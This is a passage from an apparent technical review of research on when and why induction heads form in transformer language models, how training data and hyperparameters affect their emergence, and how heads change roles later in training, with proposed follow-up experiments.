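If harder retrieval delays the heads, the delay should appear at long contexts, once the benefits of more tokens and more repeats run out. Aoyama and colleagues describe a possible case in their appendix. Among models trained with a batch size of 128 and contexts from 64 to 4,096 tokens, the heads formed later at the largest contexts. The researchers suggest that retrieval difficulty had begun to dominate, and that their law may describe only the range before this happens. They say they do not know whether the reversal is systematic or whether retrieval difficulty causes it.

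The flattening at a batch size of 16 is consistent with this, but it would also occur if the benefits ran out. A real reversal requires an opposing effect, which the learning-rate schedule could also produce. All the runs last for one billion tokens, so a model with a batch size of 128 trains for about 7,600 steps at a context of 1,024 but only 1,900 at a context of 4,096. In the longer-context run, the learning rate is already well below its peak by step 900, which alone could make the heads form at a later step.

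### What the law leaves out

Aoyama and colleagues fitted the law to runs that all had the same peak learning rate, a warm-up lasting 1% of training, the same decay schedule and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The constant e^13.26 reflects all of these choices, so there is no reason to expect the same value in runs with different settings.

The law predicts emergence far too early for Hoogland and colleagues' small language model. For that model's batch size of 100 and context of 1,024, both well inside the range of the fit, it predicts emergence at about step 1,480. The model's prefix-matching scores rose in the stage that began at step 8,500, almost six times as late. The model with the closest setting in the table, a batch size of 128 and the same context, reached its emergence point at step 970. Both models had two layers of eight heads, so depth cannot explain the difference.

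Vocabulary cannot explain this difference either, at least if it has the same effect as in the recall task. Hoogland's model had a vocabulary of 5,000, and the power of 0.79 found by Zucchet and colleagues would imply about six times *fewer* steps than with 50,257. The remaining possible causes include the learning rate, the lack of MLPs and the model's much smaller width. The model also has only 3.4 million parameters, far fewer than any model in the fit, so size may matter below some minimum. A few runs that changed one of these factors at a time would show which causes the difference.

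The choice of optimizer could matter even more. On the hardest versions of the linear task, training with Adam left the plateau up to almost 100 times sooner than training with plain gradient descent. Most language models are trained with Adam or a close variant, so this may cause few errors in practice, but it is a reason for caution about theories that assume plain gradient descent.

Learning-rate warm-up could distort the law. It covers the first 10 million tokens of every run. With a batch size of 16 and a context of 64, that takes about 9,800 steps, nearly half of the steps before emergence. With a batch size of 512 and a context of 1,024, it takes only 19. Runs with small batches and short contexts therefore spend many more steps at a low learning rate, which makes their heads seem to form later.

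This distortion is probably modest. If the learning rate rises steadily during warm-up, the model loses about half of the warm-up steps compared with training at the full rate. Subtracting the lost steps reduces the ratio between emergence at context lengths of 64 and 1,024 from 6.3 to about 5.3, so most of the context effect remains.

Learning-rate decay may exaggerate the flattening at large batch sizes. With a batch size of 512, the learning rate has already fallen to roughly 60% of its peak by the emergence point. These experiments also did not raise the learning rate with the batch size, as researchers commonly do, so large batches might bring emergence forward by more than the law suggests.

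### An experiment to isolate the toy effect

To test the quadratic delay on text, researchers would need to make the search harder without giving the model more to learn from. They could start with 64-token sequences that contain a fixed number of repeated pairs, then add unrelated text in front to lengthen them to 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 tokens. The added text would share no tokens with the final 64. Only predictions in those 64 positions would count towards the loss, and the number of sequences per batch would stay the same.

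Every model would then have the same number of useful predictions and repeated pairs at each step, and only the number of irrelevant positions would change. The learning rate should be constant after a fixed number of warm-up steps, and the batch size should be at least 512, since the toy theory assumes noiseless gradients. Checkpoints should be equally spaced in steps, and each length should have at least three seeds.

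If the delay grows quadratically with sequence length, induction heads would take 256 times as many training steps to form on the longest sequences as on the shortest. Even with an exponent of 0.3, they would take 2.3 times as many, a difference far larger than the variation of up to 16% between seeds that Aoyama and colleagues found. If the number of steps did not change with sequence length, that would mean irrelevant context does not slow the formation of these heads.

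A second set of runs could put the unrelated text between the two occurrences of each pair instead of before both. Comparing the two sets would separate the effect of distance from the effect of the number of competitors.

If the delay appeared, the researchers could restore the ordinary conditions one at a time, first by counting the predictions at every position, then by letting the added text contain repeats of its own. The change that removed most of the delay would explain why longer contexts help in real training.

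## Testing predictions about which training data produce the heads

Toy models form induction heads only if their training sequences repeat patterns, and repetition also matters in language models. Removing highly repetitive samples from the training data of small Pythia models delays the heads, and adding more makes them form earlier. The more detailed predictions have less support. The only formula for how much repetition a model needs comes from artificial text, and it wrongly predicts that models trained on ordinary web text will form no induction heads. Nobody appears to have tested on text whether first-layer heads attend to the most informative earlier token or to the nearest one.

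### Predictions from toy tasks

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained transformers to label an image after a series of labelled examples. A model could take the label from the examples (in-context learning) or store it in its weights. As Aoyama and colleagues summarise the results, three properties of the data favoured in-context learning over memorisation:

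- similar items appear in clusters (burstiness)
- items within a class vary
- the membership of the classes changes

Giving the labels a skewed, Zipfian distribution was the only change that produced both strong in-context learning and strong memorisation. In a Zipfian distribution, an item's frequency is inversely related to its rank, so a few items are very common and most are rare. Reddy, whose small network also learned to label items from examples, found that burstiness and skewed frequencies matter there too.

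Bietti and colleagues varied the triggers in their Shakespeare task, where each trigger always has the same successor within a sequence. The model learned to predict the successors more slowly when there were fewer triggers, when the triggers were fixed and all rare, and when the triggers changed from sequence to sequence. The researchers suggest that the first two changes slow learning in the output matrix because the data contain fewer successors to copy. The third seems to slow learning in the attention layers because the second-layer keys have to store a match for every token that could be a trigger.

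Zucchet and colleagues found that models learn their synthetic recall task sooner when the training data contains repetition. The dilution described earlier may explain why. If the useful item appears r times among T positions, evenly spread attention gives it r/T of the weight instead of 1/T, so the later layers receive a stronger signal from the start.

The remaining two predictions are mainly about what the model learns, rather than how fast. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata et al., 2025) argues that data diversity determines whether a transformer learns an induction head or a positional shortcut, such as always copying from a fixed distance back. Nichani and colleagues predict that a first-layer head attends to the parent token because it carries the most information.

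### Frequency and reliability

To test how repetition affects language modelling, Aoyama and colleagues split repetition into two quantities. Frequency is the share of tokens in a sequence that have already occurred in it. Reliability is the share of these repeated tokens that are followed by the same token as before.

In "the cat saw the dog and the cat slept", with each word as a token, three of the nine tokens are repeats: the second "the", the third "the" and the second "cat". Frequency is 3/9, or about 0.33. Of these repeats, only the third "the" is followed by the same word ("cat") as an earlier copy, so reliability is 1/3. Multiplying frequency by reliability gives 1/9, the number of repeated pairs per token.

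Burstiness in the image task raises both the number of opportunities to copy and the rate at which copying succeeds. In Bietti's task, the triggers have a reliability of 1 by design, and only their frequency and variety change. Neither toy experiment can therefore show whether a model needs many opportunities to copy or a high rate of success when it copies.

### Repetition in natural text

The first of Aoyama's three tests used real web text from the CC-100 corpus. Adding or deleting pairs would have broken the syntax, so the researchers cut the text into 64-token chunks and selected which ones to train on. They chose 64 tokens because almost every 1,024-token chunk contains a repeated pair. The proportion of chunks with at least one repeated pair differed between models, while batch and context sizes stayed the same.

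The model did not form induction heads during its billion tokens of training when only 30% of chunks contained repeated pairs. Above 30%, more repetition produced a steeper rise in the prefix-matching score and a higher final score. The rank correlation between repetition and steepness was 0.93 (p = 0.002). The correlation between repetition and the emergence point was −0.64, which suggests that heads emerge earlier with more repetition, but it was not significant (p = 0.12).

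These p-values imply that the correlations rest on seven models. With so few, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation with the emergence point runs from about −0.94 to 0.22, so repetition could still strongly affect when the heads emerge. The experiment confirms that repetition makes the heads develop faster once they start. It does not settle whether repetition makes them start earlier, which is closer to what the toy models predict.

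Selecting chunks by repetition also changes other properties of the text. A chunk with no repeated pair probably contains fewer common phrases such as "of the" and may come from a different kind of document. The models may therefore have differed in what else they could learn from the text.

### Sixty models on semi-natural text

For the second test, Aoyama and colleagues generated text with chosen values of frequency and reliability. They counted how often each token follows every other token in CC-100, using a vocabulary of 10,000, and sampled sequences of 64 tokens from these counts. The first half of each sequence contained no repeated tokens. They imposed the chosen frequency and reliability in the second half.

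They trained one two-layer model for each combination of ten frequencies from 0.01 to 0.9 and six reliabilities from 0.1 to 0.9. They then fitted the highest final prefix-matching score of any head with

score = σ(4.299 · (0.472 log f + 1.251 log r + 2.322)),

where f is frequency, r is reliability and σ squeezes the result into a value between 0 and 1. The mean squared error was 0.019, so a typical error is about 0.14. Setting the score to one half gives the boundary between models with and without strong induction heads:

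r = 0.156 × f^(−0.378).

At a frequency of 0.1, f^(−0.378) is 2.39, so the boundary lies at a reliability of 0.37. At a frequency of 0.9, it lies at 0.16. The table compares the fit with five of the observed models.

| Frequency | Reliability | Repeated pairs per token in the second half | Fitted score | Induction head observed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | No |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.03 | No |
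| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.24 | Yes |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.99 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.07 | No |

At a frequency of 0.1, the observed boundary lies between reliabilities of 0.2 and 0.3, so the fitted value of 0.37 is somewhat too high. At a frequency of 0.9, the fit correctly places the boundary above a reliability of 0.1.

In the last two rows, both models saw the same number of repeated pairs, but only the one with high reliability formed an induction head. In the fitted formula, doubling the reliability has the same effect as multiplying the frequency by about six. The number of repeated pairs alone is therefore a poor guide to whether the heads will form.

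A calculation of how much copying can help suggests why. Suppose the model would otherwise give B a probability q after A, but B actually follows with probability r. Learning the correct probability lowers the average loss at that position by

r log(r / q) + (1 − r) log((1 − r) / (1 − q)).

If q is 0.01, this is 0.14 nats for a reliability of 0.1 and 3.82 nats for a reliability of 0.9. Multiplying by the respective frequencies, 0.9 and 0.1, gives 0.13 nats per token for the unreliable data and 0.38 for the reliable data. The reliable data therefore reward induction about three times as much, although both have the same number of repeated pairs.

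These results support Bietti's prediction that rare triggers slow learning, since at lower frequencies the model needs higher reliability to form a head. At a frequency of 0.01, the fitted boundary is a reliability of 0.89. But the grid records only whether a strong head had formed by the end of training. A model below the boundary might have formed one later, so the boundary may partly reflect the length of the runs.

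Aoyama and colleagues found much the same boundary with their other measures. Logit attribution separated the same models, although the model with frequency and reliability both at 0.9 had only a moderate score. Recall accuracy changed more gradually near the boundary and was sometimes low even where the head scores were high.

### The boundary fails on web text

The same group measured frequency and reliability in four real corpora, so we can check whether the formula applies to them. The values below use the GPT-2 tokenizer, and the last column is the reliability the formula requires at each corpus's frequency.

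| Corpus | Context | Frequency | Reliability | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-100 | 64 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| FineWeb | 64 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Dolma | 64 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| The Pile | 64 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| CC-100 | 1,024 | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| FineWeb | 1,024 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Dolma | 1,024 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| The Pile | 1,024 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.18 |

CC-100 falls below the boundary at both context sizes. For a context of 64, the formula predicts a prefix-matching score below 0.001, but the models that Aoyama and colleagues trained on CC-100 with that context size did form induction heads. Counting only the second half of each chunk, as is necessary for the artificial data, raises the frequency to about 0.24 and the reliability to about 0.08, still far below the boundary.

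The likely reason is that averaging hides the useful repeats. In the artificial data, every repeated token has the same reliability. In real text, a first name may predict a surname almost perfectly, while a comma predicts almost nothing. If nearly all the repeated pairs in 64-token chunks of CC-100 came from 7% of the repeated tokens, each with a reliability of 0.9, those tokens would have a frequency of only 0.012. The reliability boundary at that frequency is 0.83, so they would still be enough to produce the heads.

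Reliability also varies widely between chunks. In 64-token chunks of CC-100, its standard deviation is 0.094, larger than its mean of 0.071. A model might learn induction mostly from a minority of very repetitive chunks. Aoyama and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether a uniform repetition rate sensibly simulates natural language.

Researchers could test this by generating two corpora with the same average frequency and reliability. In the first, every repeated token would have the average reliability, while in the second, a few tokens would be highly reliable and the rest unreliable. If heads formed only in models trained on the second corpus, a formula for real text would have to include the distribution of reliability as well as its mean.

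Comparing the corpora also gives a rough check on whether repetition changes the onset. Pythia was trained on the Pile, where reliability at a context of 2,048 tokens is more than three times that of CC-100. If repetition strongly affected the onset, Pythia's heads should have formed much earlier than a law fitted only to the CC-100 runs predicts. The formation times given earlier for Pythia 1B do not show a much earlier onset, but the extrapolation is so long that a moderately earlier one could go undetected.

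### Local dependency, categories and skewed frequencies

The third test used fully synthetic transition tables, also with 10,000 tokens. Aoyama and colleagues varied three properties:

- *Local dependency* means that the current token affects the probabilities of the next one.
- *Categories* are groups of tokens with similar successors, as verbs or colours have in English.
- The overall distribution of token frequencies was Zipfian, Gaussian or uniform.

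Without local dependency, every token has the same distribution of successors, so separate categories are impossible. This leaves nine kinds of data, which the group combined with several settings of frequency and reliability.

| Frequency and reliability | Data that produced induction heads, by prefix-matching score |
|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.1 | None |
| 0.1 and 0.3 | Only Zipfian data with local dependency and categories |
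| 0.9 and 0.9 | All data with local dependency, whatever the distribution or categories |

Skewed frequencies therefore help, as Chan and Reddy's results suggest, but only near the boundary and only in combination with the other two properties. With plenty of reliable repetition, even a uniform distribution was enough. The middle row also agrees with the semi-natural experiment, where data with the same frequency and reliability produced a head. Those data came from real word-pair counts, which presumably have all three properties.

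The evidence that local dependency is necessary is much weaker. Aoyama and colleagues point out that logit attribution and recall were high even without it, and that imposing repeated pairs creates dependence between tokens, so the training sequences did not really lack local dependency.

Removing local dependency also makes the next token much harder to predict. The tables with local dependency have an average uncertainty of 6.2 to 6.5 bits per token, compared with 9.5 to 13.3 bits for those without. This extra uncertainty could explain some of the difference between the models. The ambiguity matters little for ordinary language models, since words in real text always affect the words that follow.

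Researchers have not varied token frequencies in real text, so it is still unknown whether skewed frequencies matter there. They could replace each common word with one of a hundred new tokens, chosen at random for each document and kept throughout it. This would flatten the frequencies across the corpus and leave the repeats within each document unchanged. But the model would then have to infer from each document which token stood for which word, and that by itself makes in-context learning more useful. Researchers also have not tested Chan's findings on variation within classes and changing membership in language modelling.

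### Removing and repeating real training samples

Changing the real training data gives more direct evidence. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) estimated how much each training sample contributed to a given head in Pythia models with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters. They then retrained the models with the most influential samples removed or repeated.

Their estimate of a sample's influence is

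I(z) = −∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f.

L(z) is the loss on the sample z, and f measures how well the head performs. Both gradients are taken with respect to the head's own weights only. The first describes how training on z would change those weights, and the second describes how such changes would affect the head's performance. H describes the curvature of the loss, and its inverse corrects for the weights moving more easily in some directions than in others. Calculating the exact inverse would take too much computation, so the researchers approximated it.

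The researchers calculated the influence of every sample in a stretch of training during which the heads formed. In the deletion runs, they ignored the gradients from the most influential samples, at most 10% of the total. In the augmentation runs, they inserted extra copies of the most influential samples. Deletion delayed or suppressed both induction heads and previous-token heads, and augmentation made them form earlier. Deleting or repeating the same number of random samples had almost no effect.

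Random deletion has little effect, as expected from the batch-size law. Losing 10% of the samples in each batch should delay the heads by only about 4% in steps, so the much larger effect of targeted deletion must come from what the targeted samples contain.

Many of the most influential samples for induction heads were highly repetitive, including XML, LaTeX, database records and one meaningless string that repeated the same four letters. This fits the prediction that repetition helps, but the researchers selected the samples by estimated influence rather than repetition, so some other property could contribute too. They also used a language model to help write programs that generate new text with the same patterns. This synthetic text sped up the formation of induction heads in models of several sizes, which makes the patterns a more likely cause.

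In both the deletion and augmentation runs, the heads eventually reached similar scores. Chen, Luo and Pan conclude that the influential samples mainly change how fast the heads develop. This agrees with Aoyama's finding on natural text, where repetition clearly affected the slope but had no significant effect on the onset. Fitting connected straight lines to the retrained models' scores would show whether the onset also moved.

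A model can learn induction from many parts of an ordinary corpus, although some samples have much more influence than others. The top 10% of samples accounted for up to half of the total influence, yet induction scores still rose when the researchers ignored a random 95% of samples. Ignoring that share would leave about 51 of the 1,024 sequences in each Pythia batch, and the law predicts that the heads would then start to form after about three times as many steps.

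The deletion runs could also help distinguish the two explanations given earlier for why previous-token heads form. If these heads form mainly because they support induction, removing the samples that most influence induction heads should delay previous-token heads about as much as removing the samples that most influence previous-token heads themselves. If they form mainly because they help predict memorised sequences, the first deletion should delay them less than the second.

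In these experiments, in-context learning changed together with the induction heads. Chen, Luo and Pan take this as causal evidence that the heads support in-context learning. That is plausible, but repetitive text could also teach a model to use its context in other ways. Removing the induction heads from the augmented models would show how much of the improvement depends on them.

### Reweighting during training

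In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) reweighted the training data of a small language model, choosing the weights by measuring how strongly patterns in the data are linked to parts of the model. Giving induction patterns more weight produced earlier and stronger heads. Suppressing these patterns prevented the circuit from forming, whereas the Pythia models recovered after losing up to 10% of their samples. The two results fit the idea that heads need a minimum amount of useful repetition to form, though the models and methods differ.

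The effect of reweighting also depends on when it is applied. Lee and colleagues predicted in advance that it would help most when the losses on different repeated tokens were already strongly linked, a sign that the model had begun to learn induction. Reweighting did help during such a period, but it did harm when applied too early. None of the toy predictions in this section include this effect, because they all treat the data as fixed throughout training.

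This may not conflict with Wang and Murfet, who made their changes at the start of training. If their new weights stayed in place, the extra repetition would still have been present when the model became receptive. An experiment could test this by comparing three runs from the same initialization: one with extra repetition throughout, one with it only before the receptive period, and one with it only during that period. The experiment should repeat this comparison with several seeds.

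*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) extends this kind of intervention to models of 1 and 2.8 billion parameters. Its training method, HAPAX, discourages repeated sequences to suppress copying, so that the researchers can study when more abstract in-context learning emerges. Measuring when induction heads form in these runs and in matching ordinary runs would test the effect of repetition at a scale much closer to Pythia 1B.

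### Distinguishing induction from a shortcut

Kawata's prediction needs a different test because the usual prefix-matching score does not always distinguish an induction head from a positional shortcut. If 50 random tokens repeat once, the correct target is always 49 positions back, so a head that attends 49 positions back regardless of content would get a perfect score.

This shortcut is unlikely to affect models trained on ordinary text, where the distance between repeats varies, so there is no special reason to look 49 tokens back. It could matter for highly regular data. The meaningless string found in Pythia's training data repeats every four letters, so a head could predict it by looking back a fixed distance. A thousand such strings with the same period might teach the shortcut, while strings with many different periods should favour matching by content.

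Researchers can distinguish an induction head from a shortcut by measuring the score on random sequences of several lengths, with different amounts of unrelated text between the copies. An induction head should keep its high score, but a shortcut's score should fall sharply when the distance changes. Researchers could then train one model on natural text with passages repeated at a fixed distance, and another on text with passages repeated at a wide range of distances. If Kawata is right, the first model should be more likely to learn the shortcut. So far, only synthetic data supports this prediction.

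Bietti and colleagues found a related effect of trigger diversity. When every sequence had the same few triggers, their induction head was active only for those triggers, but when the triggers varied between sequences, it was active for any repeated token. Induction heads in language models work on random tokens, which suggests that ordinary text is varied enough to produce the general form.

Their model also copied unusual successors less accurately if it had trained on successors that the global bigrams already made likely. Repeated pairs in text are often common phrases, so newly formed induction circuits may at first copy expected successors better than surprising ones. Researchers could test this on public Pythia checkpoints by comparing how much one earlier occurrence of A B raises the score of B after A for common and uncommon pairs.

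### A test of the parent-token claim

Nichani and colleagues also trained transformers on synthetic sequences with two or three parents per token instead of one, and each first-layer head learned to attend to one of the parents. They did not prove that this happens, because a proof would have to explain how identical heads come to choose different parents.

In ordinary text, the most informative earlier token is usually the previous one. Previous-token heads are therefore consistent with both the theory and a general preference for nearby tokens, and equally so. To separate the two explanations, researchers need training text whose strongest dependency is at another distance.

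One way to create it is to interleave two unrelated documents, so that the words x₁ x₂ x₃ … and y₁ y₂ y₃ … become

x₁ y₁ x₂ y₂ x₃ y₃ …

Each word now depends most strongly on the word two places back, and the word immediately before it is irrelevant. Training a model on every prediction in this text would still be a poor test, because a previous-token head would still be useful. At y₂, the model has to predict x₃, which depends on x₂, the word just before y₂.

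A better test would therefore end each sequence with a repeated word, such as x₂, and count only the prediction of its successor, x₃. To find x₃ by induction, the model needs a first-layer head that attends two places back and an induction head that reads its output. A control run would place the same documents one after the other, with the same final word and target, so that the parent is the previous token.

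At each checkpoint, researchers would measure first-layer attention to the current token and to the tokens one, two and three places back. They should also generalise the prefix-matching score to

PSₖ = (1/n) Σ A(i, i − n + k), where i runs from n + 1 to 2n.

The usual score measures attention to the token k = 1 position back, while a model trained on two interleaved documents should learn heads that score highly at k = 2. If Nichani's account holds, interleaving three documents should shift that distance to three. If training instead favors nearby tokens, previous-token heads would form first in every run.

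Mixing interleaved and ordinary sequences would provide a sharper test. Let g₁ and g₂ be the values of Nichani's g at distances of one and two in the ordinary sequences, and let p be the share of interleaved ones. A single first-layer head should then prefer the token two places back if

p > (g₁ − g₂) / (2g₁ − g₂).

If g₂ is half of g₁, the preferred distance should switch when about a third of the sequences are interleaved. This assumes that early gradients in real text follow the toy formula, so the share could be wrong. But if the preferred distance stays the same even when nearly all the sequences are interleaved, the parent-token prediction has failed for that model.

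## Testing what happens to heads after they form

In the theorem of Nichani and colleagues, training ends with the first-layer head attending to the parent and almost nothing left to improve. In real language models, heads keep changing after they form. In two of the three models that Xu studied, some of the strongest early induction heads later lost the induction pattern while other heads acquired it. Some toy models do predict that heads change roles, but most of the changes they predict differ from those seen in language models. A toy account of attention sinks has done better when compared with a real training run.

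### How much of the first circuit survives

Xu compared two sets of heads in each model: those above the induction threshold at the first checkpoint where any head passed it, and those above it at the end of training. The Jaccard index measures the overlap as

J = (heads in both sets) / (heads in either set).

It is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. Xu's indices and circuit sizes imply the following counts.

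| Model | Heads in the first circuit | Heads in the final circuit | Heads in both | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.33 |
| OLMo 1B | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| OLMoE | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0.29 |

Pythia 1B and OLMoE each lost three of their first five heads, whereas OLMo 1B lost none and gained two, a difference the index does not show. The number of heads lost is therefore a better measure of turnover. The circuits also keep more of their heads than expected by chance. Random sets of five and three heads from Pythia 1B's 128 would share two or more only about 0.4% of the time.

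Some of the losses were large. OLMoE's two strongest early heads had selectivities of 165 and 156, putting 39% and 38% of their attention on the induction target. By the end of training, their selectivities were 3 and 1, with at most about 1% of their attention on the target. In Pythia 1B, a head that began almost level with L4H4 fell to around the threshold of 50. Some gains were just as large. One OLMoE head rose from 25 to 165, and a Pythia head outside the first circuit reached 113.

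This evidence comes from a single-author preprint that studied three models, with one training run each and about ten checkpoints per run (eight for OLMoE). The overlap stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 when Xu varied the threshold from 30 to 100, so the choice of threshold does not explain the turnover. Which heads leave or join probably depends on the seed.

*Time Course MechInterp* (2025) found that in OLMo 7B, the sets of heads specialised for particular answers at the last two checkpoints overlapped by only 0.2. This could mean that heads were still changing roles rapidly late in training, or that many heads sit close to the cut-off for counting as specialised. Repeating the classification at one checkpoint with fresh test inputs would show how much overlap to expect when the model has not changed.

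*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) traced individual induction heads in a model that gains layers during training. Most of its strongest final induction heads were copies of early induction heads that had been trained further, while two came from heads with low initial scores. Early heads can therefore last, at least when the training method copies them.

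Studying turnover at more checkpoints is feasible, since *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) searched for circuits at all 154 checkpoints of Pythia models, which takes more work than measuring attention. Running Xu's screen on every PolyPythias checkpoint would show when heads leave the circuit and whether three losses out of five is typical across ten seeds.

### What becomes of heads that lose the pattern

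A head can stop attending to the induction target and still help with induction. To check for this, Xu removed the heads that had lost the pattern and measured the change in accuracy on the A B … A test. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Heads removed | Role at the end of training | Change at formation | Change at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, three that lost the pattern | Attention sinks | −10.2 | +0.3 |
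| Pythia 1B, final circuit | Induction | not given | −3.8 |
| OLMoE, three that lost the pattern | One sink, two duplicate-token heads | −10.3 | −4.0 |
| OLMoE, L10H2 alone | Attention sink | not given | −0.3 |
| OLMoE, L6H1 alone | Duplicate-token head | not given | −3.1 |
| OLMoE, heads that joined late | Induction | −1.7 | −4.3 |

The heads that became attention sinks no longer mattered for this test, but L6H1, which became a duplicate-token head, still did. A duplicate-token head attends from a token to its earlier copy, which is the first step of the alternative circuit that Olsson and colleagues reported. Xu suggests that L6H1 moved from one step of the induction mechanism to another. The previously described OLMoE head that had always attended to earlier copies fits this account, because removing it had an effect of about the same size.

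Comparing heads within OLMoE rules out architecture as the reason for the difference between sinks and duplicate-token heads. But only OLMoE had induction heads that became duplicate-token heads, so nobody knows how common that change is.

These numbers also cast doubt on Xu's conclusion that the induction *ability* stays stable while the heads change. Removing three heads from Pythia 1B early in training lowered the share of sequences it completed correctly by 10.2 percentage points, so that share must have been at least 10.2% before the removal. The fully trained model completed only about 4% correctly. The circuit may still be intact, though, since removing one random group of other heads raised that figure sharply. A safer conclusion is that the model kept some induction ability throughout.

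The low final accuracy also affects the OLMoE comparison. Final accuracy is about 4 to 5%, so a loss of 4.0 points removes most of what the model can do on this test. The fall in the loss from 10.3 to 4.0 points therefore doesn't show that the three heads had become less important.

### Heads that specialise later

Some former induction heads take on a more abstract job. A function-vector head carries information about the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate, such as giving a word's opposite. To find these heads, Yin and Steinhardt first averaged each head's output over prompts with correct examples. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, replaced the head's output with that average, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose:

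FV score = p(correct answer, with the average output inserted) − p(correct answer, without it).

Across seven Pythia models and eight checkpoints, function-vector scores began to rise at around step 16,000, which is about 34 billion tokens, or 11% of the way through training. Induction heads appeared earlier, at around step 1,000. Function-vector scores kept rising gradually until the end of training, while induction scores levelled off or declined slightly. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* also found that function-vector heads emerged later than induction heads.

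Many of the heads that ended up as function-vector heads had induction scores early in training as high as those of dedicated induction heads. Their induction scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt never saw a head change in the other direction, but such a change was unlikely because hardly any head was a function-vector head before step 16,000, and most induction heads had already formed by then.

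Yin and Steinhardt consider two explanations for why a head's induction score falls. Induction may be a stepping stone that is replaced once the more useful function-vector mechanism forms. Alternatively, the head may do both jobs, and its induction score falls because its attention is split between them. They favor the first explanation because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still badly damaged few-shot accuracy. However, some function-vector heads never had a high induction score, so a function-vector head doesn't have to start as an induction head.

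The HAPAX training runs, which discourage copying, could test whether the model as a whole must develop induction before function-vector heads can form. If these heads formed at the usual time in those runs, induction would not be a necessary stage.

Gao and Gao found a similar progression in OLMo 2, from copying to something more abstract. Their prompts list sentences with arbitrary labels, such as "foo" for one class and "bar" for the other, and end with an unlabelled sentence. They worked out the circuit in three other models, each with 3 to 4 billion parameters. In that circuit, middle-layer heads write the class of each sentence into the position of its label. At the end of the prompt, later heads attend to labels whose stored class matches the unlabelled sentence and copy them. These later heads work like induction heads that match on a class instead of a token.

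In OLMo 2, this class-keyed retrieval appeared last, after the label copying and withholding described earlier. By 630 billion tokens, the 7B model could retrieve labels by class, scoring the right label 0.86 nats above the wrong one on average. The 1B model scored the wrong label higher at every checkpoint, up to 4 trillion tokens.

The evidence for the date in the 7B model is weak. At 630 billion tokens, the model answered 20 of 30 prompts correctly (67%), and guessing between two labels would do at least that well about 5% of the time. The average preference was still positive at 3.9 trillion tokens (0.72 nats), which makes it less likely that the earlier result was due to chance.

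Gao and Gao also found that the effect of a group of heads can reverse during training. Removing 16 duplicate-token heads made the early 7B model more likely to give a label when none had repeated, but made the finished 7B model less likely to do so. If these were the same 16 heads throughout, they kept their attention pattern while their contribution to the answer changed, and an attention score alone would not show that change.

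### Toy models in which induction disappears

The clearest toy-model prediction about change after heads form is that in-context learning can be temporary. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained models on data that could be predicted either from the context or from memory. The models first learned to use the context and then switched to memory, even though the training loss kept falling. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, reproduced this rise and fall in a simplified model with a gate that selects either a context-based or a memory-based predictor.

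In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) studied what happens to heads after they form. They trained a two-layer transformer with eight heads per layer and no MLPs. As in the group's 2024 experiments, each sequence contained two labelled images followed by a third to label. This time there were 12,800 classes, and each class kept its label throughout training, so the model could eventually memorise the labels.

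The finished model used both memory and context. It had memorized the label for the new image's class, but could output that label only if it appeared in the context. The change from induction to this mixed strategy took place in the first layer, where heads that had attended to the previous token began to attend to the current token instead. The second-layer heads stayed almost the same.

The group confirmed this by combining weights from different checkpoints. When they replaced an earlier checkpoint's second layer with the one from the end of training, the model behaved as before, except at checkpoints from the initial flat period. When they froze the first layer at a checkpoint, the model's strategy stopped changing.

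The two strategies also help each other. On data that only induction could solve, a new network learned very slowly, but it learned quickly when given the finished second layer from the ordinary run. A second layer from a network trained only on the mixed strategy also worked, provided the researchers took it between about 10 and 32 million sequences into training. Once the mixed strategy had fully formed, though, induction no longer appeared.

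A small formula shows why induction can form and then vanish. Let a be the first layer's previous-token attention, d its attention to its own position, and b and c the second-layer parts that both strategies share. With single numbers in place of the paper's vectors, the loss is

loss = ((1 − abc)² + μ)(1 − dbc)² + αa²d².

Here μ is the small disadvantage of induction compared with the mixed strategy, and α is how strongly the two compete for the first layer. If the model has learned induction, then a, b and c are 1 and d is 0. The loss is μ, and its gradient with respect to d is −2μ, so d starts to grow. As d grows, the last term pushes a down until the previous-token attention is gone and the loss is zero. If μ is zero, the gradient is also zero and induction stays.

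This suggested a way to make induction last. When the group used exactly the same image in the context and at the end, the match was easier to find and induction persisted. It also persisted in 12-layer models with MLPs, although with the usual data, induction in those models disappeared slowly and was not completely gone when training ended.

This version of the theory predicts that ordinary induction should last in language models, because the second A in A B … A is exactly the same token as the first, like the identical images. Consistent with this, the in-context learning gap that Olsson and colleagues measured stayed at about 0.4 nats until the end of training. Class-keyed retrieval has to match different sentences of the same class, so it is a better place to look for a decline. OLMo 2 7B shows no clear decline between 630 billion and 3.9 trillion tokens, but natural text has no fixed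 labels for the model to memorise.

The toy model does not explain the turnover in Pythia 1B. It predicts that the first-layer heads change function while the induction heads keep theirs, but in Xu's results the induction heads changed and the previous-token heads hardly did. OLMoE is a better candidate because both its previous-token heads and its heads that attend to their own position turned over. If the toy model's mechanism caused this, many of the heads that stop attending to the previous token should start attending to their own position. Xu's existing data should be enough to test this.

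### Why attention sinks form

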